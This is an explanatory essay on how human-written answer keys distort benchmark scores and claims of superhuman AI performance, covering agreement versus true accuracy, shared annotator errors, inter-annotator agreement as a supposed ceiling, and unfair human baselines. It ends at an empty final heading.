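# Human-supplied ground truth and the measurement of superhuman performance

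## What does it mean to score a system against human answers?

Most published measurements of artificial intelligence come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as questions, images or pairs of sentences, each stored with an answer. A system answers every item, a grader (usually a program) compares its answers with the stored ones, and the developers publish the share that match. Researchers call the stored answers ground truth, gold labels or the answer key. A plainer term is *reference answer*, meaning the answer that a test treats as correct.

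For many tasks, the reference answers are human judgments, such as whether a film review is favourable or an X-ray looks normal. Errors in these judgments cause little trouble while systems are much worse than people, because nearly every mismatch is then the system's mistake. They cause more once systems are about as good as the people who wrote the answers. When a person misjudges an item, a system that gets it right is marked wrong. The test may then fail to show that a system has overtaken the people who supplied the answers.

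### From a judgement to a published score

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) used a program to draw 100 images, each with 20 to 40 coloured shapes, and paid ten crowd workers to name the most common colour in each image. One image has 14 red, 15 blue and 11 yellow shapes, so the right answer is blue by one shape.

Suppose the worker whose answer goes into the key glances at this image and enters "red", which the test file stores as the reference answer. A system counts the objects in the same image and returns "blue". The grading script finds a mismatch and records a zero. It then averages the zeros and ones over all the images, and the average appears in a table as "accuracy". A reader of the table cannot tell this zero from one given to a system that answered "yellow".

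A system's *agreement score* is the share of items on which it gives the reference answer. Its *true accuracy* is the share of items it answers correctly, whether or not anyone can observe this. If m is the system's answer, g the reference answer and t the truth, the agreement score estimates P(m = g), and true accuracy is P(m = t). Most benchmarks report the agreement score and call it accuracy. Xu and colleagues trace this confusion through many earlier applications.

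The researchers' own program had drawn the shapes, so they knew the right answers and could grade the workers. The average worker was right on 83.6% of the images when telling apart three colours, and on 54.2% in a second task with five shapes. An answer key copied from one typical worker would have been wrong on about one colour image in six and nearly half of the shape images. These percentages come from crowd workers looking at cluttered pictures, so they do not carry over to radiologists, for example. But hospitals have no program that supplies the right answers, so it would be harder to check radiologists in the same way.

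An automatic grader can also mark a correct answer wrong when the answer key is right. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had apparently failed. One question asks for the tension in a rope that ties three touching balls together while a fourth rests on top, each of weight P. The reference answer is (√6/18)P. The model answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, but the benchmark's automatic evaluator gave it zero because it scores answers by the edit distance between expressions. A better grading program can fix this kind of error, but not an error in the key.

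The US Food and Drug Administration distinguishes a diagnostic test's accuracy from its agreement with another test. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers to report sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom a test flags) and specificity (the share without it whom the test clears) only when they have compared the test with a reference standard, meaning the best available method of telling whether the condition is present. If they have only some other test to compare with, they should do the same calculations but call the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", because two tests can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree the new one is not necessarily at fault. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel,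 2021) applies the same rule to medical AI, under which developers without a reference standard should claim agreement rather than accuracy.

### Where reference answers come from

How much this matters depends on whether the reference answers come from a person's judgement, a recorded outcome, or a check.

A judgement is a label that a person assigns by looking at an item and deciding, for example, whether a scan is abnormal. The Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run every year since 1991 to compare search engines, relies on judgements. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, describes the procedure from inside the institute. Each participating search engine returns documents on a topic. The organisers pool the top-ranked ones, and the person who invented the topic reads the pool and marks each document relevant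 or not. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. Soboroff notes that the assessor "is only one person", and that someone else with the same need for information would decide differently. If the organisers entered a second assessor's decisions as though they came from a search engine, that human would score below perfect. Test makers often ask several people and take the majority answer as a consensus label, which is steadier than one person's decision but still a judgement.

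An outcome is something that happens after the answer is given and does not depend on a judge's opinion of the answer. Examples include whether a patient developed cancer and whether a forecast event occurred. Outcomes can take years to occur, and somebody has to record them correctly.

A check is a procedure that tests the answer itself. A program can confirm or reject each step of a proof written in a formal language. Multiplying two proposed factors of a number shows whether they are correct. Answers like these are *checkable*, meaning they are much easier to test than to find.

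Real answer keys combine outcomes with human judgement. The FDA says a reference standard may combine several laboratory methods with clinical follow-up, and where no standard exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one from clinical criteria. The medical, laboratory and regulatory community uses "opinion and practice" to decide which method counts as the best available. Even a key made of outcomes therefore depends on a judgement about which outcomes to count.

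Scoring is most likely to mislead when it relies on human judgement but looks like an objective check. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by subject experts, with multiple-choice or short answers that a program can grade. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the questions are selected. An expert writes a question and its answer, and the organisers reject it if leading language models answer correctly. Graduate-level reviewers give feedback on the questions that remain, and then organisers and expert reviewers approve them. Phan and colleagues describe every answer as unambiguous and easily verifiable.

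One of the exam's physics questions uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a part to the number of loading cycles it survives before failing from fatigue. To get a numerical answer, the solver must assume a maximum number of cycles, and the reference answer assumes 10 million. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason through the physics questions, 1 million is an equally standard choice, but the grader marks a model wrong for using it. Although the reference answer is a single number, it depends on one expert's choice between two conventions. The study also found that 16 of the 99 questions its reviewers examined closely had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

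The admission rule may make this worse, because a model that answers correctly where the expert slipped will disagree with the expert, and the question will then count as hard. The problem is not limited to this exam. Ansari and colleagues describe a question in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, that asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two spin conventions to use. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

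### Better than which humans?

To call a system *superhuman* is to claim that its true accuracy, rather than its agreement score, is higher than that of a stated human comparison. The comparison may be a typical individual, the best individual or a panel whose members pool their answers.

In the famous contests, machines played the best individuals. IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov at chess, and IBM's Watson played the quiz champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found much looser practice in tests of language understanding. SuperGLUE, a collection of ten such tasks, has a "human baseline" for each. On a task about whether a word keeps its meaning from one sentence to another, the baseline of 80% is the mean of four individual scores. On a task about whether one sentence follows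 from another, the baseline of 93.6% comes from a majority vote of five people. The leaderboard shows both in the same row, although the first represents a typical individual and the second a panel. For the reading test SQuAD1.1, the researchers scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers to the same question, which Declerck and colleagues think probably understates what people can do.

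*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recent studies use "superforecaster level" to mean the combined forecast of a group of experts, which is harder to match than the forecast of any ordinary member of the group.

Pooling answers helps because individual mistakes partly cancel. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A system that is right 85% of the time is more accurate than any one of them but less accurate than their vote. Real readers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, so voting usually helps less than this.

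Whether a system outperforms humans can depend on whether it is compared with individual annotators or with their majority vote. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, five annotators labelled each of 10,000 test pairs according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and their majority vote became the key. SemBERT, a language model from 2020, agreed with that key on 91.9% of pairs. From the agreement among the annotators, and with some assumptions, Xu and colleagues estimated that the average annotator's true accuracy was at most 90.4%, so the model beat the typical individual. It still scored below the panel, which gets 100% because its vote is the key. The score doesn't show whether the model or the panel was right on the 8.1% of pairs where they differ.

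### Two forms of the claim

To *certify* that a system is superhuman is to give evidence that would be unlikely unless the system were better than humans. In a game, repeated wins over a world champion are such evidence. A high rate of agreement with human answers is weaker evidence, because a system gets the same credit for matching a wrong label as for matching a correct one.

The strong form of the thesis about human-supplied keys is that human answers can never show that a system is better than humans. Soboroff argues for something very close to this. If an assessor's judgements are turned into a ranking, with every relevant document ahead of every irrelevant one, that ranking gets a perfect score, which no other ranking can beat. Suppose a search engine is better than the assessor because it finds relevant documents that the assessor missed or misjudged. The key counts those documents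 as irrelevant, so the engine scores below perfect. Soboroff adds that one could instead treat the engine's output as the truth and grade the assessor against it, and the calculation would work just as well. He concludes that the "super-human" scores on benchmark datasets are "actually just measurement error".

The proof is sound, but it does not establish the strong form. It shows that no system can score higher than the answer key itself. A system can still outscore other people graded with the same key. Soboroff acknowledges that a language model can outscore many people on a standardised exam, since the candidates did not write the answer key. That comparison is informative as long as the key is mostly right on the items where the model and the candidates give different answers.

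Human answers cannot show that a system is better than humans without further assumptions about where human errors fall. Xu and colleagues state two such assumptions. The first is that when one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right about it too. The second is that when the reference answer is wrong, the system gives the true answer at least as often as it gives any particular wrong one. Under the first assumption, the annotators' agreement with one another sets an upper limit on their average true accuracy. Under the second, the system's agreement with the reference answers sets a lower limit on its true accuracy. If the system's lower limit is higher than the annotators' upper limit, the system is better than the average annotator. For SemBERT, Xu and colleagues put the confidence in this at 0.9999.

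That figure accounts only for sampling error. If SemBERT had learned the annotators' habits from training on sentences that similar people labelled, it could match their wrong answers often enough to break the second assumption, and the 0.9999 would mean very little. Xu and colleagues confirmed both assumptions on the colour and shape images, where they knew the true answers, but had no way to check them on the sentence pairs. They advise anyone who uses the method to collect a small set of true answers first, which must come from a more reliable source than the labels being tested.

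Under the strong form of the thesis, that advice is futile wherever people are the only source of answers, but under the careful form, following it is most of the work. Both forms have to be consistent with cases from Go, radiology and exam keys in which someone later found out whether the people or the system had been right.

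## How can a better answer be marked wrong?

A radiologist judges whether each of 100 X-rays is abnormal, and her answers become the answer key. If she misjudges 10, the *reference error rate*, the share of reference answers that are wrong, is 10%.

Suppose a radiologist's readings of 100 X-rays are used as the answer key, and 10 of them are wrong. A system that reads every X-ray correctly scores only 90%, because it is marked wrong on those 10. A system that copies her answers, mistakes included, scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

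Now a colleague reads the same X-rays. He also misjudges 10, 8 of which she misjudged too. These 8 are *shared errors*, items on which two judges give the same wrong answer.

| | X-rays | Colleague's marks | Perfect system's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists right | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Only the colleague wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the author of the key wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 8 | 0 |
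| Total | 100 | 96 | 90 |

The system never makes a mistake but scores 90, while the colleague scores 96. A leaderboard would list the colleague's score as the human baseline, and most readers would conclude that the system had not yet reached human level.

### When a human outscores a perfect system

The colleague gains a mark on the perfect system each time he repeats a mistake in the answer key, and loses one each time he makes a mistake that isn't in the key. Here he gains 8 marks and loses 2.

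Suppose the answer key for 100 yes/no items has r errors, a human makes h errors, and s of these errors are on the same items. The human and the key differ wherever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on (r − s) + (h − s) items, so the human scores 100 − r − h + 2s. A perfect system scores 100 − r. The human scores higher than the perfect system when 2s is greater than h, that is, when the human shares more than half of their errors with the key.

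The key's error count, r, drops out of this condition and matters only because s cannot exceed it. A colleague who made just 2 errors, both shared with the key, would score 92 and beat the perfect system. A colleague who made 20 or more errors could never beat it, because the key has only 10 errors to share.

When an item has more than two possible answers, the human and the key can be wrong in different ways, and then neither the human nor the perfect system gets a mark. The human outscores the perfect system if the items where he gives the same wrong answer as the key outnumber the items where the key is right and he is wrong.

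A system need not be perfect to be ranked below a worse one. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, derive the expected gap between any two yes/no classifiers graded with imperfect labels. Only the items on which the classifiers differ affect the gap. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 10 items and the worse one alone is right on 6, a true lead of 4. If the answer key is right on 6 of those 10 items and wrong on 4, the better classifier gains a net 2 marks there. If the key is right on all 6 of the others, the better classifier loses 6 marks and finishes 4 behind. This reversal requires the key to be more reliable on the items where the worse classifier is right than on those where the better one is. Dorner and Hardt regard that as unusual, and give the example of a classifier trained on part of the test set.

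When the better classifier is a perfect system, their expression reduces to the more-than-half condition. But they assume that labels are right more often than not on the items where the two classifiers differ, which rules out a human outscoring a perfect system. This assumption is reasonable for crowd workers who make random mistakes, but much less safe for two specialists who trained in the same way and find the same cases hard.

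Medical laboratories have encountered the milder form of the problem, in which a better test scores lower than it should. They have long diagnosed infection with campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, by growing the bacteria from a patient's sample. This culture method almost never gives a false positive, but it misses some infections. When a newer test detects a missed infection, a study that uses culture as its reference counts the result as a false positive. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, an analysis of 623 samples, found that treating culture as the truth understated both the sensitivity and the specificity of all the newer tests. Two of them had estimated sensitivities above 97%.

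### Independent errors do less harm

Suppose instead that the colleague is wrong one time in ten, whether or not the author of the key was wrong about the same X-ray. He should be right on 81 of the 90 X-rays that she read correctly and repeat her mistake on 1 of the other 10, for an expected score of 82. A system that is right 95% of the time, again independently of the key, has an expected score of 85.5 + 0.5 = 86, and a perfect system scores 90. All three scores are lower than the true accuracies, but they are in the right order.

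Dorner and Hardt prove that for yes/no items, if the key is right with probability q and errors are independent, the expected gap between two scores is the true gap multiplied by 2q − 1. A true gap of ten points would appear on average as eight with a 90% accurate key and as two with a 60% accurate key. A tester needs many more items to tell a two-point gap from chance than an eight-point one.

For questions with K possible answers, a system of true accuracy a and a key of accuracy b should agree on this share of items:

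ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(K − 1)

The first term covers items that both get right. In the second, (1 − a)(1 − b) is the chance that both are wrong, and dividing by K − 1 gives the chance that both choose the same wrong option. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong options. Under these assumptions, the score rises with a whenever the key does better than random guessing (b greater than 1/K), so ranking by score matches ranking by accuracy.

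The assumption that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options matters most when accuracy is low. On four-option questions, a human and a key that are each right 60% of the time should agree on about 41% of items. If everyone who errs picks the same tempting wrong option, the human and the key agree on 52%, so the human's score rises by 11 points with no gain in accuracy.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) reaches a similar result from slightly different assumptions about the errors. It argues that accuracy remains a robust measure when the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. Annotators who mistake one wolf in ten for a dog meet this condition if they mislabel wolves at random. They don't meet it if they mislabel the wolves that look most like dogs, and a system may well misclassify the same animals.

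*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) accounts for this dependence with a relation equivalent to the formula above plus a correction for the covariance between the system's accuracy on an item and the chance that the item's label is wrong. For yes/no items, an evaluator can compute the correction by counting how many of the key's errors the system avoids and comparing that with the number it would avoid if errors were independent. The system's score goes up by two points for each error by which the count falls short.

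A reader whose errors are independent of the key's is expected to be right on 9 of the key's 10 errors, and scores 82. The colleague from the first example was right on only 2. That is 7 fewer, and each adds 2 points to his score, which comes to 96. The copying system is right on none, so it gains 18 points and scores 100. All three have a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and their scores differ only because they share different numbers of errors with the key.

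Simulations of medical tests support the same conclusion. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* compares pairs of tests against an imperfect reference. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not. Comparisons between a system and a human baseline are open to the same bias, because people produce both the baseline and the answer key, while the system's errors may be of a different kind.

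Even with independent errors, though, the size of a score can be badly misleading. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows by simulation that an imperfect reference distorts the common measures by amounts that depend on how rare the condition is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, and a radiologist misreads 10% of the abnormal ones and 10% of the normal ones. She marks 140 as abnormal, of which 45 are abnormal and 95 are normal. A perfect system flags all 50 abnormal X-rays, including the 45 she caught. Measured against her answers, its sensitivity is 45 out of 140, or 32%, although it agrees with her on 90% of the X-rays.

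In spam filtering, machines became more accurate than the people grading them. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, note that good filters made errors on about 0.5% of carefully labelled messages, while people asked to classify email were wrong on 3% to 7%. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% may appear to have a rate between 5.5% and 6.5%. A filter with a true rate of 1% may appear to have a rate between 5% and 7%, so it could score better than the more accurate filter.

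Cormack and Kołcz then tested 17 filters on about 80,000 messages, using two sets of labels. Members of the public supplied one set, and the organisers of a spam-filtering competition had made the other more carefully. The best filter disagreed with the public's labels on 6.76% of messages and with the organisers' on 1.82%. The filters still ranked in much the same order under both sets, with no statistically significant reversals. The ranking was less stable on another measure, which looks at how well a filter's scores separate spam from legitimate mail. There, the best filter ranked in the middle under either set of labels, and came first only when Cormack and Kołcz graded it with labels made by combining all the filters' outputs. They concede that such labels may partly reflect the filters' "group think", so the labels and the filters can still share errors.

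### How much one score can tell

In the earlier example of 100 X-rays and a key with 10 errors, a system that scores 90 disagrees with the key on 10 items, but we can't tell from the score which ones. If they are the 10 items that the key has wrong, the system has made no mistakes. If they are 10 others, it has repeated all of the key's errors and added 10 of its own, so it is wrong on 20. Its true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 20%.

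The same count for other scores, with the same key and yes/no items, gives these ranges:

| Agreement score | Lowest possible true accuracy | Highest possible true accuracy | True accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70% | 90% | 87.5% |
| 85 | 75% | 95% | about 94% |
| 90 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 95 | 85% | 95% | impossible |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | impossible |

The best possible true accuracy peaks at a score of 90 and then falls, because a system can gain further marks only by repeating errors in the answer key.

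Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because new diagnostic tests are nearly always judged against an imperfect reference. Much of their early work assumed that the errors of the new test and the reference were independent, which gives a single corrected estimate. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, did this for machine classifiers, and also derived upper and lower limits on the true error rate for cases where the classifier's errors and the human labeller's are not independent. Thibodeau had bounded the bias for medical tests in 1981, but only by assuming that the reference was at least as accurate as the new test, which would rule out superhuman performance from the start if the reference were human labels.

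Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, needs no such assumption. He derives the narrowest range of sensitivity and specificity that fits the data, given only how accurate the reference is. His first example has the same numbers as the X-rays. If the reference has 90% sensitivity and specificity and agrees with the new test 90% of the time, the new test's sensitivity and specificity could be anywhere between 80% and 100%. The same data can't narrow that range without a further assumption. Conventional studies treat the reference as perfect, and so run into the limit that Soboroff described for search engines.

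Calculating the range also requires knowing the reference error rate. If a tester knows only that the rate lies between 5% and 15%, a score of 90 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 25%. Measuring the reference error rate seems to require a better reference, whose own error rate somebody would then have to measure. Obradović suggests using autopsies, biopsies and patients' responses to treatment, and statistical methods can also estimate accuracy from the agreement among several judges.

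Either of two opposite assumptions can narrow the range a great deal. Obradović considers tests with a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to make the same mistake as to avoid it. In the X-ray example, the system would then share at least 5 of the key's 10 errors, so its true accuracy could not exceed 90%, and it could be no better than the key. The lower limit from Xu and colleagues needs the reverse assumption, which on yes/no items means that the system is right on at least half of the items where the key is wrong. Its true accuracy in the example would then be at least 90%, so it could be no worse than the key.

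Which assumption is right depends on why the key is wrong. Obradović applies his assumption to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test that US regulators assessed against laboratory PCR tests. Both tests use swabs, usually from the same place, so when swabbing picks up no virus, both tend to come back negative. In the manufacturer's final results, BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of the people whom PCR had found to be infected. Obradović assumes, from published estimates, that PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. Out of 100 infected people, PCR then finds 90, and BinaxNOW finds about 76 of those. The other 10 count as healthy in the study. Allowing for the few of them that BinaxNOW could have caught, its true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%. Regulators had asked for an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%, which means a miss rate of at most 20%. BinaxNOW met that requirement when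 measured against PCR, but its true sensitivity may have been too low.

Xu and colleagues found evidence for the opposite assumption in their shape images. On the 19 images where the human answer was wrong, their weaker model was right on 11 (57.9%) and their stronger one on 17 (89.5%). The sample is tiny, and both models had learned from other computer-generated images, so, unlike SemBERT, they had little opportunity to pick up annotators' habits.

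### Scores higher than the key's own accuracy

If the key is 90% accurate and a system scores 95%, at least 5 points of its score come from matching wrong answers in the key. Independent errors can't explain this on a large test, as the last column of the table shows, but chance might on a small one. If the key's error rate averages 10% over a large pool of items, a sample of 100 will often contain only 7 errors, and a perfect system would then score 93%. With 10,000 items, chance rarely shifts a perfect system's score by even one point.

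The usual explanation is that the system has learned the answer key's mistakes. It may have seen the test answers during training, but more often the same kind of people labelled both the training and test items. If annotators regularly take sarcastic praise in film reviews at face value, a system trained on their labels will learn to do the same and will be marked correct for it on the test. Brodley and Friedl (1999) warned in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* that high accuracy on such a test set may mean only that a method has fitted the systematic errors very well. Keeping the test items out of the training data does not prevent this.

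Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, turned the warning into a rough rule. He argued that if a classifier scores above a reasonable model of a human, it may be learning noise in the labels, and nobody should conclude that it is better. Using 343 web pages that people had rated for how controversial they were, he simulated annotators who disagreed about as much as the real ones had. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the simulated humans typically scored from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on how he modelled their disagreements. The best published system had reached 0.856. He accepted its improvement over an earlier 0.743 but advised scepticism about any further gains on the same pages. Because the simulated scores vary so widely, the ceiling depends largely on which model of disagreement is chosen.

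A system with a suspiciously high score may still be more accurate than the key. On a 100-item test whose key has 10 errors, a system that scores 95 could have a true accuracy of 95% if it has copied 5 of the errors and corrected the other 5. A tester can find out by checking only the items where the system and the key differ. On a yes/no test, the system is more accurate than the key if it is right on more than half of those items.

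Cormack and Kołcz made this comparison for their best spam filter. Where it disagreed with the organisers' careful labels, they used a separate set of labels from the public to decide which was right. The public labels agreed with the filter more often, by a margin that chance would produce less than three times in a thousand. But the filter had also learned from labels supplied by the public, so it may have picked up the public's idea of what counts as spam. Cormack and Kołcz would not count that as an error, because they defined true spam as whatever most users would call spam.

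## Is agreement between humans the highest possible score?

Researchers often compare a system's score with the *human agreement rate*, which is how often two people give the same answer to the same item. Many treat this rate as a ceiling. They reason that if two people agree on 80% of items, no system can agree with a person on more than 80%, and a system that reaches 80% has finished the task. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, made a version of this idea their main hypothesis. Their program's score came close to the human agreement rate in three datasets and stayed below it in three others.

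The claim is false. But a score above the human agreement rate is also weaker evidence of superhuman ability than it looks.

### Systems above the human agreement rate

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched for the origin of the claim that human agreement limits machine performance, with help from a professional literature search service. They quote six papers that state it, some by leading researchers in language processing, and none of the six cites any evidence. Resnik and Lin, in one of the quotations, are more careful than the rest, describing human agreement as a limit on "our ability to measure automated performance" rather than on the performance itself.

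The search service then examined about 100 papers and found six that reported a total of 20 systems scoring above the human agreement rate. The median system scored 0.836, compared with a median human agreement of 0.75. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in recordings of real trials. In a contest on the timing of events in Mayo Clinic records, a few systems even scored above the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

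These 20 systems show that a system can beat the human rate, but not how often, because the search kept only systems that did. Many of the comparisons also mix two scales. The system's score is usually F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of positive items that it finds. The human score is usually kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two people who agree on 80% of an evenly balanced set of yes/no items have a kappa of 0.6 but an F1 of 0.8. Boguslav and Cohen defend the comparison for tasks such as marking phrases in a text, where chance agreement is close to zero, but not all the tasks on their list are like that.

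They also argue that the results cannot be noise, because system scores and human agreement were strongly correlated across the 20 systems (0.807). Selection alone would produce some of that correlation. If you draw pairs of independent random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep only the pairs in which the second is higher, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.5.

### Why a system can match people better than they match each other

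Suppose 70% of radiologists would call a certain X-ray abnormal and the other 30% would call it normal. Two radiologists picked at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A system that always answers "abnormal" would agree with a random radiologist 70% of the time.

If p is the share of people who give the more common answer to a yes/no item, two people chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Since 1 − p is no larger than p, that sum is at most p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. A system that always gives the more common answer agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability p, so on average it agrees with people at least as often as they agree with each other. It agrees more often on every item where people are neither unanimous nor evenly split.

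People make individual mistakes, such as misclicks or lapses in attention. Agreement between two people falls when either makes such a mistake, but agreement between a person and a system that gives the typical answer falls only when the person does. A system that learns from many people's labels tends towards the typical answer because no other answer matches more of its training labels.

This argument does not depend on which answer is correct. If the X-ray is normal, the system that answers "abnormal" is wrong, but it still agrees with 70% of radiologists. A system that correctly answers "normal" agrees with only 30%, well below the 58% rate at which radiologists agree with each other.

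If two people are each right on most yes/no items and their errors are independent, a perfect system agrees with either of them more often than they agree with each other. For the earlier pair of radiologists with independent errors, the perfect system agreed with each of them on 90% of items, and they agreed with each other on 82%. The pair who shared 8 of their 10 errors agreed with each other on 96%, compared with the perfect system's 90%. So a good imitator can score above the human agreement rate, and when people share errors, a system that is always right can score below it.

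Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated labelling and model training with artificial annotators. In their first experiment, each item is a single number, and a higher number makes an annotator more likely to answer yes. An annotator says yes half the time at 0 and about 73% of the time at 1. Two annotators label the same 100 test items, and each labels a different half of 1,000 training items. A simple statistical model learns from the training labels and then answers the test items. Over 100 runs, the average F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. The corresponding kappas were 0.16 and 0.35, so the model's higher score doesn't come from comparing one metric with another.

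Both simulated annotators follow the same rule, so the experiment also applies to one person who labels the test twice. The model's labels matched that person's labels more closely than the person's two sets of labels matched each other.

The second experiment varied how much the annotators' thresholds for "yes" differed, how consistent each annotator was, how much they relied on information hidden from the model, and whether the model's answers included random noise. The model beat the human agreement rate in 46 of the 54 combinations. In the other eight, it lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven of those its answers were also noisy. Differences between the annotators' thresholds increased the model's lead, because it learned a threshold between theirs.

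The claim may have survived so long because older systems missed much of what people notice in a text. Those systems levelled off below the human rate, as some of the tweet classifiers did. Human agreement and system scores also both fall when a task is hard, which makes human agreement look like a cap on system scores. *SemClinBr* (2022) quotes Roberts and colleagues, who read the human rate as only "an indication of how hard a recognition task is".

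The belief that agreement between humans is the highest possible score has probably cost money. Richie and colleagues point to SimLex-999, a set of word-similarity ratings collected partly because systems had reached the "inter-annotator agreement ceiling" on older sets. Those older sets may still have been useful for measuring progress.

Foley's rule that a score above a simulated human's may reflect learned noise has a similar weakness. His simulated human usually picks one of the labels that real annotators gave a page, so it repeats individual annotators' mistakes. A system that predicted the average label could beat this human without learning any noise. His caution still makes sense for a set of only 343 pages, where chance alone can raise a score.

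### The limit for graded ratings

Some tests involve grading, such as scoring the quality of an essay, and report the correlation between two sets of ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The correlation between two human raters' scores is called their *reliability*.

Suppose that each rating is the essay's underlying value T plus the rater's private slip E. The slips are unrelated to T and to each other, and equally variable for both raters. The raters have only T in common, so their correlation is

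r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

A system that predicts T exactly correlates with one rater at

Var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(T + E)) = SD(T) / SD(T + E) = √r

If Var(T) is 64 and Var(E) is 36, the raters correlate with each other at 64/100, or 0.64, and the perfect predictor correlates with either of them at 8/10, or 0.80. A system that scores 0.75 is therefore well above the correlation between raters but still below the 0.80 limit. On a large test, only a system that could predict a rater's errors would exceed that limit.

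T is whatever the raters have in common, which may not be quality. Suppose that 48 of the 64 units of variance come from the essay's quality and the other 16 from the raters' shared liking for long essays, which is unrelated to quality. A system that measures quality exactly correlates with a rater at √48/10, or about 0.69. A system that also rewards length as the raters do reaches 0.80.

### Unfair human baselines

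Even a correct ceiling is little help if the tester scores the people and the system differently. Suppose that a person and a system are each right on 80% of yes/no items, and that all errors are independent. Their agreement scores depend on the reference:

| Reference answers | Score of someone who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| One other person | 68% |
| Majority vote of three other people | 74% |
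| Majority vote of three people, including the one being scored | 84% |

A person and a system can be equally accurate and still get different scores. If the tester scores the person against one colleague and the system against the majority vote of three people, the system can appear six points better. If the tester scores both against the vote and the person took part in it, the person can appear ten points better. Graded ratings have the same problem. A rater with a reliability of 0.64 correlates at 0.64 with another such rater but at about 0.75 with the average of four others.

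The human baseline for the reading test SQuAD1.1, which scored one worker against the others, is probably too low. Declerck and colleagues found several more problems in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the human baseline of 89.0% comes from 100 items, about 3% of the test set, while systems answer the whole set. The best system they list scores 92.4%. With 100 items, the margin of error on the human figure is about six points either way, so the 3.4-point lead could easily be chance.

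Pay and preparation also differed. Workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on several others earned $23.75. Systems had learned from thousands of examples labelled in the same way as the test, whereas people had at most a short training session. Declerck and colleagues concluded in 2023 that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance on these tests, but that the data didn't show humans to be better, either.

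Later proposals try to standardise how human performance is measured and reported. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited, along with the statistical uncertainty and any important differences between the human and AI tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the systems. It also proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample is a reasonable comparison for general abilities, but outperforming it would mean little in radiology.

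Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that "human level" depends on whoever the researchers happened to recruit, often graduate students or crowd workers. They would rate each item by the share of the world's population that could answer it. On a base-10 scale, an item that one person in 100 would get right is at level 2, and one that one person in 1,000 would get right is at level 3. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the people who did take a test, given their age, schooling and other details. They checked the method by predicting a full group's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version made small errors, but the extrapolation from these groups to all of humanity remains unchecked.

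These proposals improve the comparison but not the answer key. A radiologist who takes the same test as the system, under the same conditions, can still outscore a perfect system by giving the same wrong answers that appear in the key.

### Peak Ground Truth

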